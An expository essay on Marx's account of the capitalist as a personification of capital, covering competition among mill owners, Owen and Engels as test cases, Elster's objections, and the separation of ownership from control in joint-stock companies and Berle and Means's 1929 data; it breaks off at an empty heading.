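# Capitalists as Personifications of Capital: Could AI Systems Take the Owner's Place?

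## What Marx means by calling the capitalist a personification of capital

In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx, the German philosopher and critic of political economy, examines an economy in which private owners hire workers for wages and sell what the workers make. Marx calls these owners capitalists. He shows little interest in them as individuals and treats each one as a "personification" of capital, meaning a person who carries out what capital requires. On this view, personal greed does not explain why owners keep turning money into more money, since a more generous person in the same position would soon do much the same.

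Marx was describing human owners. He never asked whether, if an owner matters only for the role he plays, another person, or something such as an AI system, could play it instead. The answer depends on exactly what Marx meant by personification, which depends on what he meant by capital.

### Capital as a movement

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx defines capital by what its owner does with it, whereas in everyday speech the word means a stock of money or equipment. He contrasts two ways of using money in a market. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, where a commodity is a good that someone offers for sale. The exchange ends there because the peasant has the clothes he wanted. A merchant instead buys in order to sell, which Marx writes as M–C–M. If the merchant spends £100 on cotton and resells it for £100, he has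 gained nothing and would have taken less risk by keeping his money. The circuit makes sense only if the second sum is larger than the first, so Marx rewrites it as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. In his example, the merchant resells the cotton for £110. The extra £10 is surplus value, and the money that goes through this circuit is capital.

The circuit has no natural stopping point. Clothes satisfy a want, but £110 is a limited sum just as £100 was, so any reason the merchant had to increase the £100 is also a reason to increase the £110. If he locks the £110 away, it becomes a hoard and earns nothing.

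Trade alone doesn't explain where the £10 comes from. If one trader gains by outwitting another, the other loses the same amount, and the two together are no richer. In *Vampires, Foetuses and Ventriloquism*, a study of the metaphors in *Capital*, Reddleman picks out the comic image Marx uses for this puzzle. The man with money is still a *Kapitalistenraupe*, a capitalist caterpillar. He must buy and sell everything at its value and still come away with more than he put in.

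Marx's solution is wage labour. People who own no workshops, land or machines live by selling their labour-power, their capacity to work for a certain time. The employer pays what that capacity is worth, which is roughly what a worker needs to live on. But a day's work can add more value than the day's wage costs. Suppose a mill owner advances £80 for cotton, coal and wear on the machines, and £20 for a day's wages. The £80 passes into the value of the yarn unchanged. The spinners work for twelve hours and add £30 of new value, so the yarn sells for £110. They replace their own wages in the first eight hours and work the other four for the owner. His £10 is surplus value in Marx's full sense, the value workers add beyond their wages, which Marx regards as the source of profit.

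The owner may spend the £10 on dinners and begin again with £100, or he may add it to his outlay. If the proportions hold, £110 then becomes £121, and £121 becomes £133.10. Marx's term for turning surplus value into additional capital is "accumulation."

Marx's explanation of the £10 rests on the labour theory of value, which holds that the labour time needed to make a good determines its value. Most economists today reject that theory. The idea of personification depends on it less than one might expect, because Marx introduces the capitalist as personified capital in chapter 4, based on the circuit M–C–M′, and does not turn to the purchase of labour-power until chapter 6.

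### The passages

Marx first states the idea as a disclaimer in his 1867 preface to *Capital*. He writes that he does not paint the capitalist and the landlord in rosy colours, but deals with individuals "only in so far as they are the personifications of economic categories". He adds that his standpoint, less than any other, can hold individuals responsible for relations they remain products of, however far they may rise above them in their own minds. Marx does not deny that a factory owner has a life outside this role, but he leaves it out of the book because it does not help to explain the economy.

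Chapter 2 gives a reason why economic categories need persons. Marx opens it by observing that commodities cannot take themselves to market. They need guardians, who must recognise one another as private owners and part with their goods only by mutual consent. A contract is thus a relation between two wills, though Marx thinks it merely reflects an economic relation between the parties. People in a market exist for one another as representatives of what they have to sell, and the "characters who appear on the economic stage" personify the relations between them. Personification now covers workers as well as owners, and it depends on dealings between people.

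In chapter 4 Marx applies the idea of personification to capital. The purpose of the circuit is to expand value, whoever runs it. The owner adopts this purpose, and so far as it is his sole motive, he is "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". Marx adds that the money starts from and returns to his person, "or rather his pocket". The capitalist and the miser both have a boundless appetite for wealth, but the miser tries to save his money from circulation, while the capitalist keeps putting it back in. Marx thus makes motive part of the definition of a capitalist. An owner who shuts a profitable mill because he wants more leisure is still rich, but he is not acting as a capitalist when he shuts it.

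In the same chapter, Marx describes value as an active force that expands by itself and lays golden eggs. This apparent self-movement consists entirely of what owners and workers do. Taken literally, the description would contradict chapter 2, since goods that cannot take themselves to market cannot multiply on their own either. On Reddleman's reading, capital looks like a creature with a life of its own, and Marx deliberately exaggerates this appearance so that readers will notice that capital is a relation between people.

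By the end of this part of the book, the owner of money has found labour-power for sale, and Marx remarks that the faces of his *dramatis personae*, his cast of characters, have changed. The owner of money now strides ahead as a capitalist. The seller of labour-power follows as his worker, and Marx compares him to someone who has brought his own hide to market and can expect only a tanning. The two men are the same people as before, but their relationship has changed from buyer and seller to employer and employee.

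In chapter 10, on the length of the working day, Marx writes that as a capitalist, the employer is only capital personified, and that his soul is the soul of capital, whose single drive is to create surplus value by absorbing as much labour as possible. Marx then has a worker tell the employer that he may be a model citizen, and perhaps a member of the R.S.P.C.A., the animal welfare society, but "the thing you represent" has no heart in its breast. Even a kind employer will press for the longer day because, Marx argues, competitors would undersell him if he eased off. The role also extends to his private spending, as Marx says the old-fashioned capitalist regards his own consumption as a sin against his function, which is to accumulate.

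Marx states the idea most plainly in *Results of the Direct Production Process* (also translated as "Results of the Immediate Process of Production"), a chapter he drafted for the first volume of *Capital* and then left out. He writes there that the capitalist's functions are simply the functions of capital, which a person performs with consciousness and will, and that the worker is likewise labour personified. This makes the capitalist a functionary, someone who carries out a task whose aim he has not set. Marx's plan for the chapter adds that capitalist production produces commodities and surplus value and also reproduces the whole relation it started from, a point the published passages leave in the background. At the end of the year there is again an owner with money and workers who must sell their labour-power. The owner's position, from which someone commands capital and claims its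 gains, can therefore outlast anyone who fills it.

Marx used the word "function" strictly. In an aside in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, he comments that a capitalist who does some simple labour himself is not then operating as a capitalist, "as mere personification, capital incarnate". A mill owner who spends an afternoon carrying bales, for example, is acting as a labourer during that time. Marx treats work that arises from the functions specific to capital as a different matter and leaves it for separate study.

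### The words behind the English

In the version given in *The theatre of economic categories* (Baasch, 2020), Marx writes that people's economic "character masks" are only the personifications of economic relations, and that people confront one another as the "bearers" of those relations. This is closer to his wording than the phrase about characters on an economic stage. The German words are *Charaktermaske*, *Personifikation* and *Träger*.

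English readers rarely saw the word "masks" in Marx. According to Engels's *Editor's Prefaces*, Marx's old friend Samuel Moore began the 1887 translation, Edward Aveling took over a portion when Moore ran short of time, Marx's daughter Eleanor checked the quotations, and Engels compared the result with the original. Their version of the sentence keeps the stage but omits the masks and the clause about bearers. In the preface, they translated "bearers" as "embodiments". Ben Fowkes's 1976 Penguin translation restored "bearers" in the preface but also left out the masks. The French edition was no help either. Marx supervised it and admitted that he had often had to flatten the German.

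Fowkes's English translation of Marx has the phrase "the economic character of capitalist". In *character masks and whatnot*, Holdren looked up the German and concluded that Marx had written something like "the character-mask of capitalist". The difference is considerable, because an English reader will take a person's character to be something inside them, whereas a mask is something they wear.

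Paul Reitter translated and Paul North edited the newest English edition of *Capital*, published in 2024. It is the first English translation based on the last German edition that Marx himself revised, and it includes North's annotations.

### Mask, personification and bearer

Marx uses "character mask", "personification" and "bearer" side by side, but each term describes a different aspect of the same person. The mill owner's character mask is the part of employer, which he plays towards the spinners. He is the personification of capital insofar as his purpose is to turn £100 into £110, and he stands for capital because it cannot hire or sell anything by itself. He is also the bearer of a relation between people who own mills and people who do not, along with the interests attached to it. He could not bear that relation alone, just as no one could be a landlord without tenants.

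*Träger* has caused the most trouble. Baasch separates two senses of the word. A person who bears a title or wears a coat remains distinct from it, whereas a beam that bears a roof is part of the building. In *Reading Capital* (1965), the French philosopher Louis Althusser and his students adopted the second sense. They read individuals as supports of a structure, and one of the students, Étienne Balibar, concluded that individuals are "nothing more than masks". Baasch objects that a mask has a wearer. He cites a passage in which Marx mocks economists who cannot think of the means of production apart from the character masks currently attached to them, just as a slave-owner cannot think of a worker except as a slave. The masks in that passage are on things, such as a loom, which is capital only when an owner employs spinners and weavers for profit.

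In *The human mask*, Haider discusses Baasch's essay and recalls that Althusser was attacking the seemingly obvious belief that the actors of history also write its text. Althusser was close to Marx on that point, since Marx's capitalist does not write his own part. But Baasch is more convincing about Marx's wording. Marx says "only in so far as" in the preface and again in chapter 4, and the phrase would be unnecessary if these people were nothing more than the part they play. The German philosopher Alfred Schmidt had made a related complaint to Althusser's follower Nicos Poulantzas at a conference in Frankfurt in 1967. Schmidt told him that Marx had criticized the reduction of human beings to mere bearers, whereas Poulantzas had made it a scientific norm.

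On the German stage, a *Charaktermaske* was a mask or costume that let the audience recognise a type at first sight, like the mask of the old merchant Pantalone in the *commedia dell'arte*, the Italian improvised comedy. This origin helps to prevent the misreading of Marx's term as a disguise, which would hide who somebody is. A spinner looking for work has to know which of the men at the gate is the employer, and need know nothing else about him. If the mask conceals anything, it is the relation behind the role, because people come to mistake the role for a natural quality of the person or the loom.

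Hypocrisy does not fit either, because a hypocrite pretends to feelings he lacks. The employer in chapter 10 may sincerely love animals, and the worker's complaint would still stand.

A character mask also differs somewhat from a "social role", a concept made popular by the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in which every society has roles and everyone fills several. As Baasch reports, the Frankfurt philosopher Theodor Adorno disliked that concept because it treated people's play-acting as a general fact of life and ignored its economic cause, which he thought Marx's term supplied. Marx used the term less strictly than Adorno did, and in chapter 1 he also applies it to medieval lords and serfs. The particular part and the way people come to play it are specific to capitalism. Baasch stresses that nobody assigns the parts. People take them up through private contracts that they are legally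 free to refuse, even if their circumstances leave them little choice.

Owners can lose their position as capitalists. In the sentence that Holdren examined, Marx writes that a man keeps the role of capitalist "only if his money constantly functions as capital". Holdren points out that owners regularly fail to meet this condition and lose the position, so they act under a constant threat of losing it. A prosperous owner will also act very differently in the role from one who is struggling to stay in business. Marx describes capitalism in something like its ideal average, and how closely any actual owner fits that description has to be investigated.

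## How competition makes owners act as functionaries

Owners who fail to keep using their money as capital lose their position, and the pressure on them comes mostly from other owners. In chapter 24 of *Capital*, on accumulation, Marx writes that competition makes each capitalist feel the laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws". These laws include tendencies to cut costs, lengthen the working day and turn profit into additional capital. They are external because they reach an owner through the prices and output of other firms, whatever he wants. Marx adds that an owner has to keep extending his capital to preserve it.

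### Two mills

Suppose two mills each make 1,000 bales of the same cloth a year. A bale costs £90 to make and sells for £100, so each owner earns £10,000. The first owner then buys faster machines. They cut the cost of a bale to £80, but only if they run at full capacity, which doubles his output to 2,000 bales. He can't sell that much at the old price, so he charges £88. His profit per bale falls from £10 to £8, but his total profit rises to £16,000.

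The second owner has changed nothing, but he is now in trouble. If he holds his price at £100, his customers go to the first mill. If he matches the £88, he loses £2 on every bale. To stay in business for long, he must cut his own costs, whether or not he likes the new machines. Once he has them, the first owner's advantage disappears. Each mill must now sell 2,000 bales a year, twice as many as before, to keep its costs at £80 a bale. With 4,000 bales on the market, the price will probably fall again.

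The example follows one in chapter 12, where Marx imagines a capitalist whose workers make 12 articles a day, which sell at a shilling each. The capitalist finds a way to make 24 in the same time, sells them at tenpence to attract enough buyers, and raises his daily surplus-value from one shilling to three. His competitors must adopt the method because he is underselling them, and once they do, his extra gain disappears. In a footnote, Marx quotes a 1720 pamphlet on the East India trade, which describes how one man's labour-saving method produces in his neighbours "a kind of necessity and emulation".

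Competition makes even the kind employer of chapter 10 press for a longer working day. Marx cites an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms deplored the long hours that children worked but believed no agreement among manufacturers could prevent them, so they asked Parliament for a law.

When cotton was expensive, manufacturers in Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. They had a commercial reason, since a law would also have bound the wealthier firms. The rules that bind an owner's rivals therefore partly determine what competition forces him to do.

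### Three routes to the same conduct

Seeing new machines in every mill isn't enough to tell why the owners bought them. One owner may want more profit and would have bought the machines even without rivals. Another would rather have kept the old looms and the old pace, but buys the machines because he is losing money. A third refuses to buy them and never changes his mind. If he has £10,000 in reserve and loses £2,000 a year, he closes after five years, and every remaining mill then has the new machines.

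The claim that owners are functionaries, people whose aim the system sets, depends on the reluctant owner, who acts as his profit-seeking neighbour does although his wishes differ. The neighbour is poor evidence for the claim because he may only be following his own taste, and an owner with other tastes might have acted otherwise. The stubborn owner's failure also matters, because the threat to the reluctant owner is empty unless owners who refuse really do go under. But elimination alone would explain only why the surviving firms are the ones that cut their costs. It would not make any particular owner a functionary, since the stubborn owner does as he pleases for five years before he fails.

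Marx attributes the profit-seeker's taste for profit partly to capitalism itself. In chapter 12, he says that the laws of capitalist production enter the individual capitalist's mind as the motives that direct his business. Chapter 24 again compares the capitalist with the miser, whose passion for wealth is a personal quirk, while the capitalist's is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is "but one of the wheels". This is plausible for a man who grew up in the trade and has never heard success described any other way. However, Marx does not trace how it happens, and in chapter 12 he explicitly postpones the question of how competition acts on individual capitals. It is much easier to demonstrate the second mill's losses than to show where the first owner's ambition came from.

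### Enjoyment against accumulation

The more of his profit an owner spends on his household, the less he can add to his capital. Marx says that the capitalist alone makes this division and calls it "his deliberate act", which seems inconsistent with describing him as a wheel in a mechanism.

The two descriptions fit together if competition determines only part of how an owner divides his profit. Suppose a mill owner who makes a profit of £10,000 must put £6,000 of it into machinery to keep up with his rivals. He can spend or invest the other £4,000 as he likes. That choice is real, and it may matter a good deal to his family, his workers or the causes he supports. But the sum he can choose how to use shrinks when his rivals invest more. A firm that paid out none of its profit could reinvest the whole £10,000.

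Marx thinks the conflict between the two uses changed as capitalism grew. He takes his history from a 1795 book by a Dr Aikin, who described four periods in Manchester's trade. In the first, manufacturers worked hard for a living. In the second, they had small fortunes but still lived plainly. Even in the early eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to shake their heads, and no one active in business kept his own carriage until 1758. Luxury began in the third period and spread widely in the fourth, the last thirty years of the century.

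The early manufacturers made such low profits that they could expand only by living like misers. Their successors made enough to expand and live well. An owner who reinvests four-fifths of a surplus of £1,500 adds £1,200 to his capital and lives on £300. If his surplus doubles and he reinvests the same share, he adds £2,400 and lives on £600. Some of his luxury also helps the business, because a show of wealth makes it easier to borrow. Marx writes that luxury now "enters into capital's expenses of representation".

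Marx thinks the modern capitalist is no longer merely capital incarnate. Borrowing a line from Goethe's *Faust*, he says the capitalist has two souls, one that wants to accumulate and one that wants to enjoy. Around 1820, the economist Thomas Malthus had proposed to relieve this conflict by having manufacturers accumulate while landlords, office-holders and clergymen spent. The manufacturers, long used to good living, protested loudly.

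### Engels, Owen and a generous monopolist

Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, was a partner for years in his father's textile business in Manchester. In *People as puppets?*, the psychoanalyst Andreas Peglau treats him as a counterexample to Marx's account of capitalists. Engels returned to the firm at thirty, largely to support Marx, and regularly sent Marx's family more than half his annual income. He complained of "dogged commerce" and left at 49. Marx's daughter Eleanor remembered him waving his cane and singing as he came home on his last day. Peglau finds it grotesque to call Engels personified capital, since Engels did far more to weaken capitalism than to strengthen it.

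That may be a fair judgment of Engels's life, but it does not settle whether he acted as a functionary at work. His gifts came out of the income that an owner is free to spend, and how he spent it did not affect the firm's costs or prices. At the office he attended to business with unexpected zeal, by Peglau's own account, though his workers also had better conditions than most. Engels saw no contradiction, and wrote in 1883 that one could perfectly well be a stockbroker and a socialist at the same time.

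Defending Marx this way is risky, because if every generous act counts as something an owner does outside his role, no conduct could be evidence against the thesis. To be testable, the thesis has to predict that owners who depart from the role in running the business will eventually suffer for it.

Robert Owen is a much harder case, because he did that and prospered. At 28 he took over the management of a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland, which soon employed more than 2,000 people. As Peglau recounts, Owen cut the working day from as much as 16 hours to 10½, banned night work and raised the minimum age for child workers from five to ten. He opened a school, and a shop that sold goods without profit. When a lack of raw materials stopped the mill for four months in 1806, he kept paying full wages. The mill still remained unusually profitable for more than twenty years, until Owen left.

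So competition did not require every mill to work a 16-hour day. Rested workers may have spun better yarn, in which case Owen had found a cheaper method that his rivals overlooked. Or New Lanark, which specialised in fine yarn, may have made enough profit to absorb the expense of shorter hours. Either way, an employer who said that his rivals left him no choice may have been mistaken or making a convenient excuse. That casts some doubt on the Staffordshire potters' plea in 1863, half a century after Owen's reforms, that they could do nothing by themselves.

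Owen did meet limits, though some of them came from his shareholders. They resisted him, and in 1813 he founded a company whose investors would receive interest on their capital, while the rest of the profit would go to the children's education and the workers' welfare. He also campaigned for five years for the factory law of 1819, which suggests that he did not expect his example to persuade other employers. At New Lanark he was still making money for investors, if on unusual terms, which counts against Peglau's view that he threw off the character mask altogether. He came closer to doing so in the 1820s, when he spent four-fifths of his fortune on a cooperative settlement in Indiana.

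A monopolist has more freedom than either man. If the first mill owner held a patent on his machines, he could make cloth for £80 a bale and sell it for £100 without fear of being undersold. He could give his workers another £10 a bale and still make £10 for himself. If he had no debts or fellow shareholders, he could do this for as long as the patent lasted. Competition in cloth wouldn't prevent it, though his own greed might. The functionary thesis is weak here, and it becomes stronger only as other pressures return, for instance if he needs to borrow or a rival invents a substitute.

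Marx's thesis is therefore a matter of degree. In *character masks and whatnot*, Holdren borrows from the cultural critic Raymond Williams and the historian E. P. Thompson the idea that a system exerts pressures and sets limits. This idea fits Owen better than the image of the wheel does, because a wheel cannot turn slightly slower than its machine requires.

### Elster's objection

The political theorist Jon Elster thinks that Marxists often attribute purposes to capital without saying how those purposes could affect anyone. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he complains that Marx made "capital in general" logically prior to competition between firms, as if the whole could explain its parts. Elster also objects to functional explanation, which accounts for a practice by its effects, when no one can say how the effects keep the practice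 going. For example, the fact that long hours benefit capital does not explain why a mill works them. The economist John Roemer similarly argues in *"Rational choice" Marxism* that Marxists cannot explain unemployment by capital's need for a docile workforce, because in a competitive economy no agent looks after the needs of capital.

Elster does allow functional explanations that come with a mechanism. Natural selection is the standard example. Bears with thick fur survive the cold better and leave more offspring, so the benefit of thick fur helps to explain why bears have it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar questions with a teacher's comments, quotes a passage in which Elster accepts the same reasoning about competition between firms. The teacher adds that selection among firms works through the choices of managers, owners,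 buyers and sellers, and that the features that help a firm survive need not have been chosen for the sake of profit. For example, an owner who reinvests because his church disapproves of luxury may stay in business just as a greedy owner does.

The external coercive laws are a mechanism of this kind, and the example of the two mills involves only two owners, their customers and their costs. This answers Elster on cost-cutting and reinvestment. It does not answer Roemer, because no mill gains an advantage over its neighbours by keeping other people out of work. Nor does it explain how reinvestment began, since selection can only spread a practice that some owners already follow. Here Elster has a point against the argument from M–C–M′. He accuses Marx of using sleight of hand to derive the motive to reinvest from the concept of money, whereas the sociologist Max Weber devoted vast empirical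 studies to that motive's origins.

Elster wanted every social explanation to rest on the desires and beliefs of individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces this demand to Weber and illustrates it with an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Each person who walks through a wood takes the easiest way and tramples it slightly, which makes it easier for the next person, until there is a path that no one planned. Accumulation could likewise have a direction without anyone intending the overall result. But an owner who doesn't accumulate can go bankrupt, while a walker who ignores the path faces no such penalty.

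In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright accept Elster's demand for mechanisms but deny that social explanations can be reduced to facts about individuals. The mills give some reason to agree with them. The second owner may buy his machines out of fear, pride or concern for his children's inheritance. A full account of the purchase would include his motive, but the pressure on him is the same whatever the motive, and only the prices and costs explain that pressure. Elster grants that Marx often reasons from what individuals want, as when Marx assumes that entrepreneurs choose between techniques to increase their profits.

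### Puppets and responsibility

Peglau's own objection is psychological. He reads *Capital* as saying that owners behave like machines to avoid bankruptcy and workers do so to avoid hunger, so Marx doesn't need to consider other motives or people who act differently. The chapter on accumulation is evidence against this reading. Marx writes there that classical political economy sees the capitalist as only "a machine for the conversion of this surplus-value into additional capital", while Marx's own capitalist has two souls and deliberately chooses what to do with his profits.

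Part of the objection still holds. As Peglau points out, no one has to become a capitalist, and owners have personal motives for taking on the role and staying in it. Competition can explain why a mill owner buys machines, but not why he keeps the mill instead of selling it and teaching music. Marx says little about these motives, which matter if most people who seek the role already wanted what it requires.

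It also matters for blame. Peglau argues that owners can quit without risking their lives, at worst becoming poorer or having to work for wages, and that Marx wrongly excuses them as instruments of capital. In the preface to *Capital*, however, Marx excuses individuals only from blame for the relations between classes, which no mill owner created. He leaves open whether an owner is responsible for locking a fire door or putting a nine-year-old on the night shift. In a note to chapter 10, he criticizes one owner by name, calling a letter from the manufacturer and philanthropist Ashworth to a factory inspector "disgusting".

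Someone can be responsible for an act without having chosen its purpose, as a bailiff may be for how he carries out an eviction. The second mill owner did not choose the price of £88, but he chose how to meet it, and buying machines is different from making children work longer. The fewer options his rivals leave him, the less sense it makes to blame him for the choice. But even an owner whose rivals leave him no options can ask for a law, as the potters did.

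Political theorists have recently debated a related question, that of impersonal domination. In their sense, people are dominated when they live under a power they cannot control, even if whoever holds it is kind. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that the market itself dominates everyone, including capitalists, because they must all adapt to the combined effect of choices that no one directs. Nicholas Vrousalis puts more weight on the owners, who control whether and how other people work and support the property laws that give them this control. On his view, Owen's workers still depended on Owen's goodwill, however well he treated them.

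Both accounts can be true of the same mill, where the owner cannot set the price of cloth but does decide whether his workers keep their jobs. The accounts differ over who is to blame. If the market alone dominates, there may be nobody to blame, but owners who use their influence to preserve the rules share responsibility for them. The small Blackburn employers who promised money for the nine-hours campaign were subject to the same laws of competition as the richer employers who had expanded at their expense, but they at least tried to change the rules.

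## Which of the owner's functions have already passed to others

The owner of the second mill raised the money, chose the machines, gave the orders, kept an eye on his foremen and took the profit or loss. He could hand over some of these jobs and keep others, though it is easy to speak of "the owner's function" as a single thing when one man does them all. Anyone who asks whether an AI system or another person could take his place therefore has to ask about each job separately.

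The legal reference site FindLaw attributes two things to an owner who manages his own firm. He makes its decisions, and he has a claim to the profits left over once the firm has met its costs and fixed debts. Economists call this remainder the residual, and whoever is entitled to it the residual claimant. A finer division gives seven functions:

1. Directing production, which means organising the work and giving orders from day to day.
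2. Choosing investments, such as new looms, a second mill or a different trade.
3. Monitoring managers, which includes appointing and replacing them.
4. Supplying capital and bearing the loss if the business fails.
5. Holding legal title to the mill and the yarn.
6. Receiving the residual.
7. Consuming whatever part of the residual does not go back into the business.

### The conductor and the instruments

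Marx himself began to divide the owner's position into parts. In chapter 23 of *Capital Vol. III Part V*, which Engels edited from Marx's drafts after Marx's death, he considers a manufacturer who works with borrowed money. If the mill that turns £100 into £110 runs on a loan at 4 per cent, the manufacturer pays the lender £4 and keeps £6, which Marx calls profit of enterprise. Because the lender only owns the capital and the manufacturer only uses it, Marx distinguishes capital as property from capital as a function. He adds that a manufacturer who uses his own £100 learns to divide his profit the same way, counting £4 as interest on his capital and £6 as profit of enterprise. The division of the £10 makes no difference to the spinners, who still work four hours a day without pay.

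The manufacturer tends to regard his £6 as wages for hard work. Marx replies that the work has a market price, because managers do it for a salary. If a manager will run the mill for £1 and the lender takes his £4, the remaining £5 goes to a man who neither put up the money nor ran the mill. A non-Marxist economist would say that the £5 pays him for taking a risk. If the yarn sells for only £102, the manufacturer still owes £1 to the manager and £4 to the lender, and he is £3 out of pocket. This is a fair reply as long as he has £3 to lose, but if he has nothing, the loss falls on the people he owes.

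Marx gives two reasons why supervision is needed. Any work that many people do together needs someone to coordinate it, as an orchestra needs a conductor, and he expects that to be true under every economic system. Supervision is also needed because workers and owners are in conflict, and this need was greatest under slavery. An owner can delegate both kinds of supervision. Aristotle had observed that masters who could afford an overseer left the drudgery to him and took up politics or philosophy. Marx remarks that the industrialists of his own day could also hire managers, but did not take up these pursuits.

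Marx thinks that by his time a capitalist who ran his own factory could easily have hired someone else to do it, just as a conductor need not own the orchestra's instruments. His best evidence is that after every crisis, the English factory districts had plenty of ruined manufacturers who would manage their former factories for low wages, often for creditors who had become the new owners. Such a man might give the same orders as before, but the profit now went to the new owner. In a footnote, Engels adds a case he knew of personally. After a manufacturer failed following the crisis of 1868, his former workers formed a co-operative to run the factory and hired him as its manager.

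Co-operative factories interested Marx because they had no private capitalist. The workers owned the business and paid the manager. The published accounts of English co-operatives, which Marx followed up to 1864, showed above-average profits after deducting the manager's wages, even though some co-operatives paid more interest than private manufacturers. He attributed the higher profits to more economical use of materials and equipment. The accounts may overstate how profitable co-operatives were in general, since those that had already failed would not have been publishing accounts. But a few working factories were enough to show that production can go on without a private capitalist.

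The co-operatives did not show that production for a market can go on without anyone in the owner's position. In *The Role of Credit in Capitalist Production*, chapter 27 of the same volume, Marx says that the workers in a co-operative become "their own capitalist". They use the factory to employ themselves and still have to sell their yarn at a price their competitors help to set. He sees the co-operatives as the first sprouts of a new form of production, but thinks they inevitably reproduce the defects of the existing system.

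### From mill owner to shareholder

A joint-stock company raises its capital by selling shares to many people, most of whom have no part in running it. In chapter 27, Marx argues that this divides the mill owner's role. The active capitalist becomes a "mere manager" of other people's money, and the owner becomes a "mere money-capitalist". Even if shareholders receive the whole profit as dividends, they receive it only for owning, as a lender receives interest. Marx thinks this shows that profit was never a wage for the owner's work, because a dividend clearly isn't a wage when the shareholder has never visited the mill.

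Marx had concluded in chapter 23 that "only the functionary remains and the capitalist disappears as superfluous from the production process." In the first volume of *Capital*, the functionary was the owner, but here he is an employee who has no title to the capital and performs all the functions the active capitalist once did. Marx limits the claim to the production process, and a shareholder who no longer has a role there can still collect a dividend.

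The idea of personification is harder to apply once firms use borrowed funds and salaried managers because, as the economist J. W. Mason points out, it is no longer obvious which of the people involved is the capitalist. In the first volume of Marx's *Capital*, the capitalist gives capital his consciousness and will, and the money returns to him. In a joint-stock company, managers supply most of the will that directs the business, while the money returns to the shareholders.

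Most of a firm's capital can also come from people who have no claim to the residual. Marx cites the London and Westminster Bank, whose shareholders had paid in £1,000,000 by 1863, while its customers had deposited more than £14,500,000. The depositors received interest, while the shareholders, who had supplied about 6 per cent of the money, received a dividend of 30 per cent. The shareholders would have been the first to lose if the bank's loans had gone bad, but a large enough loss would have reached the depositors too.

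Monitoring passed to company directors, who earned at least a guinea for each weekly meeting. Marx concluded from bankruptcy court proceedings that their fees were generally in inverse proportion to the supervising they did. When one director, Timothy Abraham Curtis, went bankrupt, his accounts showed an income of between £800 and £900 a year from directorships. Companies were eager to have him on their boards because he had been associated with the Bank of England and the East India House.

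Engels went further in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), arguing that salaried employees now performed all the social functions of the capitalist. The capitalist was left to pocket dividends, clip the coupons that entitled him to interest, and gamble on the stock exchange. Engels wrote that capitalism had first pushed out workers and was now pushing out capitalists, although it did not immediately make them unemployed. He did not think this ended capitalism, because the employees of a joint-stock company were still wage workers. They would remain wage workers even if the state took the company over and became the "national capitalist".

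Whether Engels was right to say "all" depends on whether trading shares serves a social function. He saw the stock exchange only as a place where capitalists rob one another. An economist might answer that investors who buy shares in a promising railway and sell those of a failing one help move capital to where it is useful, and that this is a social function even if they enjoy it as gambling. On that view, employees had taken over directing production by 1880, but shareholders still helped choose investments.

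### The 200 largest American companies

Marx and Engels had described a tendency and illustrated it with a few cases. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means tried to measure it in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), which became the standard reference on the subject. They relied heavily on Means's article *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), in which he distinguished ownership, control and management. An owner has an interest in a firm, meaning that he expects to benefit from it. Whoever controls the firm has power over it, and a manager acts for it. If a child inherits a business, for instance, the child has the interest and a guardian has the power. Means reasoned that control of a large company usually belongs to whoever can choose most of the board of directors.

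No shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad could do that. At the end of 1929, the largest, a savings association of the railroad's employees, held 0.34 per cent of the shares, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election, attend the meeting and cast a vote that hardly counted, or sign a proxy, a form that gave the vote to people the managers had picked. The managers could virtually choose their own successors. The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next Pope.

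Other people kept control with very little money of their own. The Van Sweringen brothers owned most of a company that held a large stake in a second, which held a stake in a third, and so on down to the railways. They invested less than $20 million and controlled eight major railways with assets of more than $2 billion.

Means classified the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies by who ultimately controlled them. He generally treated a holding of about 20 per cent as the minimum a shareholder needed for control. Where he found no holding that large, he usually classified the company as controlled by its managers.

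| Who had ultimate control in 1929 | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| Holders of a small stake, through a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority shareholders | 23% | 14% |
| Majority shareholders | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of all or nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A receiver | 1% | negligible |

These percentages look more exact than they are. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the others he drew on newspaper reports, and in some cases on what people on Wall Street generally believed.

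Means also noticed that legal title had passed to the company even where the owner kept every other function. Henry Ford and his family held all the shares in the Ford Motor Company, and Ford ran it as he pleased. In ordinary speech he owned its factories, but legally the company owned them.

Two well-known books soon drew larger conclusions. James Burnham, an American political theorist and former Trotskyist, argued in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that managers were becoming a new ruling class. He thought that ownership without control was ownership in name only, and expected the state to take over industry and the managers to rule through the state. The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), was more concerned with innovation. He defined an entrepreneur as someone who brings a new product or method into use, whether or not the money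 is his own. In large companies, teams of salaried specialists were turning this into routine work. Schumpeter believed that as founders became obsolete, the fortunes they made would gradually disappear, and so would the class with the most reason to defend private property.

Both men were right that employees were taking over work owners had once done, but they inferred too quickly that private ownership would collapse as a result. Founders have not disappeared either. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, a device much like the ones Means described in the 1920s.

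### Did the families really leave?

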